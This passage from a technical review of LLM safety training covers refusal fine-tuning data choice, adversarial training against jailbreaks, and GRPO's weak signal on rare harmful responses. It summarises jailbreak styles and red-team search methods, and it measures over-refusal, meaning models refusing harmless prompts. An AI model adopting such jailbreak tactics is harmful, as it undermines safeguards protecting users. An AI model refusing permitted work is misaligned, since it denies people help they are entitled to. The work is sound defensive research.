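| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
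| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also made both models refuse most look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) and a third to a half of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding look-alikes to the training data reversed much of this over-refusal but raised attack success by a few percentage points. With the random mix, attack success against the 8B model on a second set of adversarial prompts was 4.4% after training, higher than the 3.2% before training.

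### Why the hardest half is safer and refuses more

A random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts. Based on the published distribution, the 8B model's average failure rate is roughly 38% on its hardest half and 21% on a random half. Imitation training has a stronger effect on prompts the model fails more often, so training on the hardest half moves the model further toward refusal. Because harmful jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes share a style, the model also becomes somewhat more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

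Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the hardest prompts teach aggressive refusal while the broader random half teaches finer distinctions, but they did not test this. The two runs also differ in prompt order, which goes from hardest to easiest in the hard run and is shuffled in the random run. The paper lists only one random seed.

Training on the hardest half might just make the model more cautious, which a developer could also do by adding fewer look-alikes to the random half. A rough check is to imagine sending some requests to the random-mixed 8B model and the rest to the one trained on the random half alone. If requests were split so that attack success was 5.1%, the two models together would refuse about 58% of look-alikes. The hardest-half mix refused 49%, and on the 3B model it also has an advantage of about nine points in the same calculation. Choosing hard prompts therefore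 seems to give a real but modest benefit beyond extra caution. A random half with a better-chosen ratio might match it, but nobody has run that comparison.

When training includes no harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the choice of harmful prompts makes little difference. The model can learn to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak, which blocks nearly every attack, and it can learn this from either the prompts it already handles or the ones it fails. Adding harmless look-alikes discourages blanket refusal, so the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the choice of harmful prompts starts to matter.

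### Keeping handled cases in the data

When training leaves out the cases a model already handles, the model can get worse at them, as happened in the control runs. On ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, attack success against the 8B model rose from 1.1% to 6.8% after training on its own responses to ordinary harmless prompts, and to 8.1% after training on twice as many. For the 3B model, attack success fell from 20.1% to 11.8% on WildJailbreak but rose from 8.0% to 10.6% on ClearHarm. A developer who checked only WildJailbreak would have concluded that the 3B model had become much safer.

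In the earlier paper *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues built WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied these prompts. It contains direct and disguised requests, each in harmful and harmless versions. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full safety mix had 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds of request.

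| Safety data | Direct harmful, answered | Disguised harmful, answered | Direct harmless, refused | Disguised harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

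Training on disguised requests alone left the model answering 20.8% of direct harmful requests, the kind that safety-trained models usually handle best. A team that collects only successful jailbreaks could make the same mistake. But this model started without refusal training, so the result shows that it needed training on both kinds of request, not that it forgot one. The disguised test prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, so its scores on them are probably inflated.

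Developers often fine-tune a model for another purpose, and they can add safety examples to keep it from losing its refusals. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples work best. Their method, behavior-aware sampling, picks examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal and spreads them evenly across types of harm. They added these to 20,000 general examples and trained Llama 2 7B on the mix. When they trained it on the general examples alone, about 58% of attacks succeeded.

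| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples and very little by 500. Over-refusal rose as the researchers added more examples. They seem to have used the base version of Llama 2, which has few refusals to forget, so their smaller test on Llama 3 Instruct is more relevant to forgetting. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.70 with behavior-aware sampling and 0.83 with random sampling.

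This selection did not use the model's failure rates. The results suggest that a small set of refusals covering many kinds of harm can protect existing behavior, and a developer could combine such a set with hard prompts. Coverage matters because a model may overfit to a narrow set of risks. *DataRx* (2026) found that raising the share of safety data during fine-tuning on math problems sometimes increased attack success, and suggests such overfitting as the cause.

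### The ratio of harmful to harmless prompts

Equal numbers of safety examples and examples against over-refusal are a common starting point. Gupta and colleagues used one harmless look-alike per harmful prompt. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal and settled on 1,200 of each. That ratio suited one set of models and data and may not suit others.

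The kind of harmless prompts used in refusal training can matter far more than the number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained a Llama 3 model without built-in refusals to refuse harmful requests, using either 248 of these matched prompts or about 22,000 general ones as the harmless data. With the general prompts, the model refused 57% of ordinary chat requests and 96% of grade-school math problems. With the matched prompts, it refused 21% and 1%, but attack success on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. They identified refusals by keyword matching, so the exact figures are less certain than the large differences.

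In *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, adding harmless prompts to the harmful ones used in training made a model only slightly less safe. Before reinforcement learning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 70.9% of the time against a small Qwen model. Training reduced that rate to 14.7% with harmful prompts alone, 15.8% with both kinds and 37.2% with harmless prompts alone. The model trained on both kinds still answered 91.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in one test, down from 97.6% before training. *RAPO* does not report that figure for the other two runs, so it is unclear how much over-refusal the mixing prevented.

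Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each harmless look-alike and dropped the prompt if the model refused all four times. This left a gap in the training data much like the one left by the always-failed prompts. For the 8B model, the dropped prompts were only 9% of the look-alikes but accounted for about half of all its refusals, because the overall refusal rate was 17.5%. Writing helpful answers for some of these prompts might reduce over-refusal more than adding prompts the model already answers.

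The ratio can also vary by topic, rather than stay fixed across the whole dataset, because some harms are more severe than others. A developer might accept many unnecessary refusals about nerve agents but very few about phishing, where employees often need help recognizing a scam.

### Where the safe responses come from

A model's own safe responses are convenient to train on because they match its usual style and abilities. When a model has no safe response to a jailbreak, it may still refuse the same request without the disguise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collect the model's response to the plain request and train the model to respond the same way to the disguised version. This makes it possible to train on prompts the model always fails. It also avoids training on old refusals, which may reflect an outdated policy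 or the weaker writing of an earlier model.

The method fails if the model also answers the plain request. For that case, Gupta and colleagues propose that a stronger model write a safe response, the model in training rewrite it in its own style, and the judges check the result. For severe requests, a human expert should probably check it too.

Preferred responses from preference datasets are a poor substitute. Jiang and colleagues trained one model to imitate responses from public safety data, including two preference datasets. It answered 66.0% of direct harmful requests, while the model trained without safety data answered 59.1%. They suspect that many "preferred" responses were only better than the alternative, which fits the labeling problems Kumar and colleagues found.

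Training on fixed responses can also damage other abilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method in which the model writes a new response to the disguised prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the plain request, scores every token of that response. Both methods cut attack success on held-out jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 4%. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, training on fixed responses caused much more over-refusal and reduced accuracy on three capability tests to single digits. The other method preserved much more of the model's ability, but it needs new responses throughout training and still depends on the model handling the plain request well.

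The wording of the safe response also affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 safety examples, using either a stock refusal followed by reasons or the reasons alone. Without the stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 39%. It still answered only 2% of the harmful requests in one test, but in another test that share rose from 2% to 6%. The trade may be worthwhile for everyday requests, but a developer should test the most harmful requests separately before accepting it.

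### When to stop

Additional refusal training usually improves safety by less and less while increasing over-refusal. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, going from 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples lowered attack success by only 1.6 points. Gupta and colleagues stopped at half the pool, but they chose that cutoff after looking at the distribution of failure rates, and another dataset could need a different cutoff.

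It is better to save the model at regular intervals and test each version on both harmful and harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tracks harmful answers and over-refusal after each pass through the training data. A developer can set a maximum refusal rate in advance for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, then choose the version with the least expected harm from those within the limit.

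If training starts with the prompts the model fails most often, stopping early leaves out the ones it rarely fails, however severe they are. Severe prompts should therefore come near the beginning of the run, even if the model has failed on them only once.

### Signs that a model has learned to refuse a style

A model can reach a low attack success rate either by recognizing harm or by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. A developer can distinguish the two by testing direct and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained only on disguised harmful requests answered 1.0% of those but 32.1% of direct harmful ones, and it refused 54.8% of disguised harmless requests. If it had learned to recognize the harm, the direct requests should have been easier to refuse.

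Minimal rewrites are a more sensitive test. Before refusal training, the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues used refused 3.6% of their harmless rewrites. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 96% when further rewording removed many of the original details. Refusals on unrelated tasks, such as the math problems, are another clear sign of over-refusal.

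Learning to refuse a style is especially risky for severe requests, because an attacker can switch to a style that the training data lacks.

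## Adversarial training, which searches for failures the data lack

Developers who train a model on a fixed set of prompts can't directly correct a failure that none of those prompts triggers. In adversarial training, a person or a program searches for inputs the current model gets wrong, labelers check that each one is a real failure, and developers retrain the model with the new examples included. They then search again, since the retrained model may still fail in ways the first search missed.

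Methods that reweight the existing data, such as focal loss, CVaR and group DRO, cannot replace the search, because a kind of jailbreak that is missing from the training set contributes nothing to the update at any weight.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the founding experiment in using this loop against rare, high-stakes failures. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to story characters as a mild stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed the next one. Their 304-million-parameter classifier then estimated the probability of an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a cutoff.

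The first classifier learned from 166,210 labeled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of search followed.

| Round | Method of search | Snippets for training | Labeled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote snippets by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors rewrote snippets with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

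Contractors could submit a snippet once the classifier's estimated probability of injury fell below 5%, so a failed case here is a snippet that describes an injury but scored below that threshold. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. Partway through the first and third rounds, the researchers switched the contractors to a classifier trained on the examples collected so far.

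Labelers marked only about a third of the 18,910 snippets from the search as injurious. Without that check, training would have taught the classifier to flag the rest, more than 12,000 snippets, as well. The researchers removed one original snippet for each new one to keep the training set the same size. Original snippets still made up 89% of the final classifier's data.

The final tests used a much stricter cutoff, between 0.17% and 0.21%, the lowest at which human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. It blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, with or without adversarial training. A story generator can propose another sentence when one is blocked, but few chatbots could use such a strict cutoff, because a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless.

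### Why the ordinary test showed no gain

The researchers tested each classifier on 100,033 new snippets from ordinary stories, 2,447 of which described injuries. The original classifier missed 2 of those, and the classifiers after rounds one, two and three missed 3, 2 and 2, so adversarial training brought no improvement on this test. But the average time a contractor needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

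The ordinary test could hardly have shown an improvement. The strict cutoff already caught 99.9% of the injuries and missed two, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 0.3% for the true miss rate. If adversarial training had halved that rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test snippets were also a random sample of ordinary stories, so they probably contained very few of the oddly phrased injuries that take a contractor 20 minutes to write.

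The time it takes to find a failure is a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics, they found more direct injuries. The doubling in search time therefore applies to these contractors, and a more skilled attacker might be slowed less.

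Some of the gain carried over from one kind of search to another. Classifiers trained only on the hand-written and paraphrased snippets already took longer to break with the tool. But snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that three rounds of search had missed, rather than side effects of the new training.

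### The same dispute in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have also argued about which cases adversarial training should emphasize. They mostly study changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. The picture still shows the same thing, so its label stays correct and a program can run the search without labelers. Standard adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, solves

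$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximization searches for the change δ, within an allowed range Δ, that most increases the loss on image x with label y. The outer minimization trains the parameters θ on the altered images. In practice, the search takes about ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss. Adversarial training therefore already uses a high-loss version of every image, so the dispute was over whether all images should count equally.

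In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) argued for emphasizing failures. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack, along with an equal number that it classified correctly, and retrained the network while leaving one of the two sets unattacked. Accuracy under attack fell sharply when they left the misclassified images unattacked, but changed little when they left out attacks on the correctly classified ones.

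A second test complicates that conclusion. They attacked every image but used a weaker attack on one of the two sets. Accuracy hardly changed when the misclassified images got the weak attack, but it tended to fall when the correctly classified images did. The network needed training on attacked versions of both sets, but the attack had to be strong only for the images it classified correctly.

The MART method penalizes the network for changing its answer under attack and multiplies this penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right label for the unaltered image. On a larger network, accuracy under the usual attack at the end of training rose from 49.3% to 57.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 84.2%. The weighting accounts for only part of the gain, because MART also changes the main loss, and robustness dropped substantially without that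 change.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued for gentler attacks. A strong attack early in training can mix up the classes inside the network so badly that training cannot separate them. Their method stops the search when the network gets the image wrong, or soon after. As the network improves, fooling it takes more steps, so the attacks grow stronger without a preset schedule.

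*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) later reported that the gentler method raised final accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 88.2%, with no loss under the usual attack. But under a longer attack, at the best point in each training run, its accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 51.3% for standard training.

### A reweighting method that failed under a different attack

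That comparison came from the paper that introduced GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to images near the boundary between two classes. The reasoning is that fitting attacked images uses up a network's capacity, and that the many images which are hard to attack would otherwise crowd out the few that are easy to attack. GAIRAT counts the steps κ, out of at most K, for which an image survives the search. With σ as in the DPO formula and λ as a constant, the weight before rescaling is equivalent to

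$$w = \sigma\left(2\lambda + 10\left(1-\frac{2\kappa}{K}\right)\right)$$

In GAIRAT with λ = 0, an image that the network already gets wrong has about 22,000 times the weight of one that survives every step of the attack. The method raised final accuracy under the usual attack from 46.7% to 53.8%.

The gain disappeared when Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they multiplied the network's output scores by ten while computing the attack, which strengthened the signal that guides the search. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 43.9%, while standard training never fell below 46% in their tests. Part of GAIRAT's apparent robustness therefore arose because the usual attack had become worse at finding failures that were still there.

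*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) identifies another cause, which is that weights based on a single attack neglect many images that a different attack could exploit. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images weights below 0.2, and the images most vulnerable to one attack were often different from those most vulnerable to another.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and averaged the results over four training runs. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, under the kind of attack used in training, and under a broader suite of four attacks.

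| Method | Images it emphasizes | Unaltered | Familiar attack | Broader suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 84.1% | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| MART | Misclassified | 80.3% | 54.0% | 47.6% |
| GAIRAT | Quickly fooled | 83.3% | 54.9% | 32.9% |
| VIR-AT | Vulnerable, with a minimum weight for all | 84.6% | 56.4% | 48.2% |

Every reweighting method beat standard training on the familiar attack, but none clearly beat it on the broader suite. VIR-AT, the paper's own method, avoided GAIRAT's collapse, but its lead of 0.3 points on the broader suite is within the variation between runs. A second version, built on a different training method, TRADES, raised accuracy on the broader suite from 48.3% to 51.0%. But it also at least doubled the strength of TRADES's robustness penalty on every image, so the gain may have little to do with which images got more weight.

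A safety team could repeat the mistake in GAIRAT by measuring failure rates with one style of jailbreak and then giving almost no weight to the requests that the model refuses in that style. Setting a minimum weight for handled cases takes little effort and protects against this, and testing with a different kind of attack would reveal the problem.

### Searching inside a language model

Searching over text is slower than searching over pixels, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Many recent methods avoid searching over text by shifting the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, or the model's internal activations, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. They then train the model to refuse despite the shift. These shifts need not correspond to any real prompt, so tests with real jailbreaks measure how well the training transfers to attacks that the model did not train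 on.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The first five numeric columns give attack success rates, and the sixth gives the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. The seventh gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered, and the eighth gives its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

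| Training | Optimized text | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Plain request, repeated | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Embedding shifts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Activation shifts | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
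| Embedding shifts and optimized text | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Generated prompts and embedding shifts | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. They used a second language model to write many natural-sounding prompts that could lead to a given harmful response, kept the ones that worked best on the target model, and applied embedding shifts while training on them.

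For the "plain request, repeated" column, the researchers sampled several responses to each of the 100 requests without disguising them. Before adversarial training, 33 requests drew a harmful response, and after training with embedding shifts, none did. This is a sign that searching for unusual inputs can also reduce occasional failures on ordinary ones, though many more samples per request could still turn up rarer failures.

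The main drawback is over-refusal. With the new method, Llama's MMLU score did not fall, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by about 20 percentage points. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, that share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, while MMLU fell by only 1.6 points. Developers can tune the method to refuse less, but when Hu and colleagues kept compliance close to the original model's, the method was only about as robust to generated prompts as earlier methods, which had blocked at most 23% of such attacks on Llama.

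They also tested whether to train on prompts the model fails. From 1,000 generated prompts per harmful behavior, they trained one model on the 16 most likely to draw the harmful response and another on the 16 least likely to. With compliance held equal, the first model resisted 78% of generated-prompt attacks and the second resisted 39%. A model trained on just one prompt of the most effective kind for each behavior resisted 46%.

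This strongly supports emphasizing failed cases within adversarial training, although the test attacks came from the same generator as the training prompts. Variety also helped, since going from 1 to 16 effective prompts per behavior raised resistance from 46% to 78%.

### Does it only patch known failures?

Adversarial training with embedding shifts involved no real jailbreaks, yet it cut the success rates of three of the five attacks on Llama to nearly zero and more than halved the success rate of a fourth. The main objection to adversarial training, that it fixes only the failures somebody found, is therefore wrong in its extreme form.

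The fifth attack fits the objection. Its success rate with generated prompts fell only from 98% to 88%, and fell much further only after Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from the same generator. On the other four attacks, their method did about as well as embedding shifts alone. Nearly all of the improvement in the "any attack" column, from 88% to 36%, therefore came from adding a known attack to the training data. That improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would handle an unknown attack.

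Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, using seven prompt attacks that none of their own training prompts used. They scored responses for harm from 0 to 100 and found that the protection from four earlier training methods varied with the attack. When requests were disguised as programming tasks, the four methods lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2. Chen and Wang's implementation of Hu and colleagues' method scored 19.4. When requests were translated, the same four methods cut the average from 15.8 to about 6.

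Chen and colleagues suspected that earlier methods produced too few kinds of failure, often just direct compliance. Their search learns 512 different shifts to an early layer of the model and measures the average change c that each one causes in a later layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix C whose columns are these changes, which satisfies

$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_k \|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only when the changes are at right angles. The search can therefore raise the left side by making each change larger or the changes less alike. On harmful requests, the learned shifts produced role-play, code and answers in other languages, although nobody had supplied examples of those styles.

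Training the models to refuse under all of these shifts lowered the score on programming disguises to 6.3 for Qwen, from 22.3 to 8.3 for Llama-3-8B, and from 25.9 to 8.9 for Mistral-7B. The method did not outperform the earlier ones in every test. With Llama, for instance, three of the four earlier methods beat it or came within about 0.1 points on an attack that puts several examples in the prompt.

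Over-refusal rose from 5.6% to 12.5% for Qwen, from 10.0% to 19.5% for Llama and from 1.2% to 4.2% for Mistral. The increases for Qwen and Llama were smaller than with any of the earlier methods. But the harmless test prompts came from the same benchmark as some of the training prompts, so over-refusal on other prompts could be higher. Average accuracy on the academic tests fell by 2.6 points for Qwen and by 0.8 points each for Llama and Mistral.

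Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. In a separate experiment, training on the 64 most dissimilar shifts worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked much better than training on a single shift. A small, varied set can therefore be enough. But they did not test 64 similar shifts or 64 random ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

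Training may provide broad protection without a search for failures. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on positive character traits instead of specific harmful behaviors, and reports robustness comparable to training with activation shifts, using about a thousandth as many samples. If that robustness holds against disguises such as code, it would weaken the case for resource-intensive searches, though developers would still need searches to test the result.

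### Directing the search at severe harms

A search for failures tends to turn up the ones that are easiest to find. If a team rewards its testers for each successful jailbreak, and the model writes phishing emails half the time, the testers will submit those long before they find a way to get nerve-agent instructions. Similarly, Redwood's contractors drifted toward borderline injuries because a borderline snippet counted as much as a horrifying one.

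Developers can counter this by setting aside search time for each type of severe harm and rewarding testers more for finding more severe failures. They should also change search methods between rounds, since the same testers using the same tactics will keep finding the same kinds of failure. Forty hours of searching for nerve-agent instructions may produce nothing to train on, but the developer would still learn roughly how hard such a failure is to find for someone with similar skill and tools. A zero on an ordinary benchmark would be less informative.

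## Reinforcement learning when the harmful response is rare

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training, and each update makes the bad ones less likely. An update acts directly only on responses the model writes, so training seldom directly corrects a harmful response that the model gives once in 1,000 tries to a prompt. Reinforcement learning still looks better suited to this problem than searching for new prompts, which does not help much when the prompt is already in the training set.

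### How group-based reinforcement learning works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, often eight. The checker gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In safety training, a judge can replace the checker and give safe responses a reward of 1.

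If k of the G responses are good, the average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. Each good response therefore has an advantage of √((G−k)/k), and each bad one has an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)). In a group with seven safe responses and one harmful one, each safe response gets 0.38 and the harmful one gets −2.65.

Let s₊ be the average change to the model that would make the good responses more likely, and s₋ the same for the bad ones. Weighting each response's change by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

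$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;s_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;s_-\right] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the size of the update is set by the factor √(k(G−k))/G, where k is the number of good responses out of G. With eight responses, the factor is 0.5 when four are good, 0.33 when seven are good, and zero when all or none are. The formula holds for rewards of 0 or 1 and for the first update on fresh responses, and it leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

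A group in which every response gets the same reward is called a silent group, and GRPO learns nothing from it. In this section, p is the chance that a sampled response is good, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Silent groups are common even in data that developers chose for training. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, as would 17% of groups of 64. In a simulation that started from the model's success rates on these problems, the silent share rose toward 100% as the model learned to solve more of them.

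Two variants of GRPO change how much each group counts. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which makes the update size k(G−k)/G² for a group with k good responses out of G. That is 0.25 for an even split and 0.11 for seven good responses out of eight, so uneven groups lose more influence than under GRPO. DAPO discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups.

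### A prompt that fails once in 1,000 responses

The nerve-agent request has a p of 0.999. A group of eight responses therefore has a 0.999⁸, or 99.2%, chance of being silent, since the chance that all eight are harmful is negligible. About one group in 125 contains a harmful response. A training run that uses the prompt ten times would sample 80 responses and have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one harmful response. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 responses, or 375 groups.

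When a group contains a harmful response, GRPO's update size is 0.33, two-thirds of the maximum. Nearly all of the difficulty is in sampling that response in the first place. Averaged over all groups, the update for the phishing request, which the model fails half the time, is about 176 times as large as the update for the nerve-agent request. Under Dr. GRPO the ratio is 250.

Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a failure and because they give a lone failure a larger negative advantage, equal to −√(G−1) in a group of G responses. Suppose 3,000 responses to the nerve-agent request include three harmful ones. If the three harmful ones fall into separate groups of eight, each gets an advantage of −2.65. In a single group of 3,000, each would get −31.6, about twelve times as much.

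Bay and Yearick's formula for choosing a group size gives a similar result. G should be at least 1/(0.8p(1−p)) to get 90% of the average update that an unlimited group would give, which is about 1,250 for the nerve-agent request. They note that the formula underestimates the size needed when p is close to 0 or 1. Few developers could use groups that large for every prompt, but they might be able to for a few hundred of the most severe ones.

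The training signal also weakens as the model improves. If training cuts the failure rate to one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses contains a failure. The model may still improve on one prompt by learning from similar ones. If it fails once in 1,000 responses on each of 1,000 different requests about chemical weapons, a single pass with groups of eight would produce about eight failures, and correcting those could make the model safer on the other requests.

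### Filters that discard the prompt as solved

Since silent groups waste computing time, many researchers choose prompts of medium difficulty, which usually produce mixed groups. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) defines medium difficulty as three to five correct responses out of eight. The nerve-agent request would meet that condition about once in 18 million groups. It would fall outside even the easiest of the paper's five bands, which requires five to seven correct responses, 99.2% of the time.

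DAPO does less harm, because it discards a group only after sampling it. If one of the eight responses is harmful, the group stays in the batch. A filter that scores every prompt once before training is riskier, because it would almost certainly label the nerve-agent request as solved and remove it. The run would never sample another response to that request.

A solved prompt may not stay solved, either. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 grade-school math problems through a GRPO run, sampling 32 responses to each at every checkpoint. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, but the rate for 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, ignoring swings below their main cutoff of 12.5 points. Some of these reversals could be sampling noise, since only 5% of the problems reversed when the cutoff was 25 points.

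If the failure rate on the nerve-agent request rose from 0.1% to 1% during training, the share of groups with a harmful response would rise from 0.8% to 7.7%, and GRPO would start to counteract the increase. It can do so only if the prompt is still in the training pool, so developers who filter for difficulty should exempt severe prompts.

### Hard, medium and easy prompts in reasoning research

Most of the evidence on how example difficulty affects GRPO comes from math. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which examples to use when the budget allows only a tenth of the training set. They measured difficulty by sampling five responses to each of 7,473 grade-school problems, then trained separate models on the easiest, middle and hardest tenths and on a random tenth. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of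 training groups with mixed rewards.

| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 34.2 (34.1%) | 29.5 (19.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 39.4 (29.5%) | 34.9 (18.4%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 37.3 (40.2%) | 36.2 (21.5%) |

Training on the hardest problems produced the largest gains for all three models, which Pikus and colleagues attribute to those problems' larger share of mixed groups. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the random tenth produced larger gains than the middle tenth every time, despite having fewer mixed groups. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it must have started at 61% or below. That is low for grade-school math, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that had not yet mastered the easy problems,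 gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest tenth and 40.3 from the hardest.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Its researchers trained two small math models on easy, medium or hard problems. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

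The two papers use "hard" differently. In the first, the hardest tenth of problems still produced mixed groups 30–40% of the time, so the model must have solved many of them fairly often. In the second, a hard problem was one the model had failed in all eight attempts. Both results fit the idea that a model trained with GRPO learns most from problems it sometimes solves.

Training on hard problems can also reinforce bad habits when the model gets a rare reward for the wrong reason. In one case from the 2026 paper, a model answered a geometry problem with only the number 40 and earned the full reward because the number was correct. A lone success in a group of eight responses gets an advantage of 2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces it. When the researchers trained on one hard problem at a time, some models improved and others ended up worse than before training.

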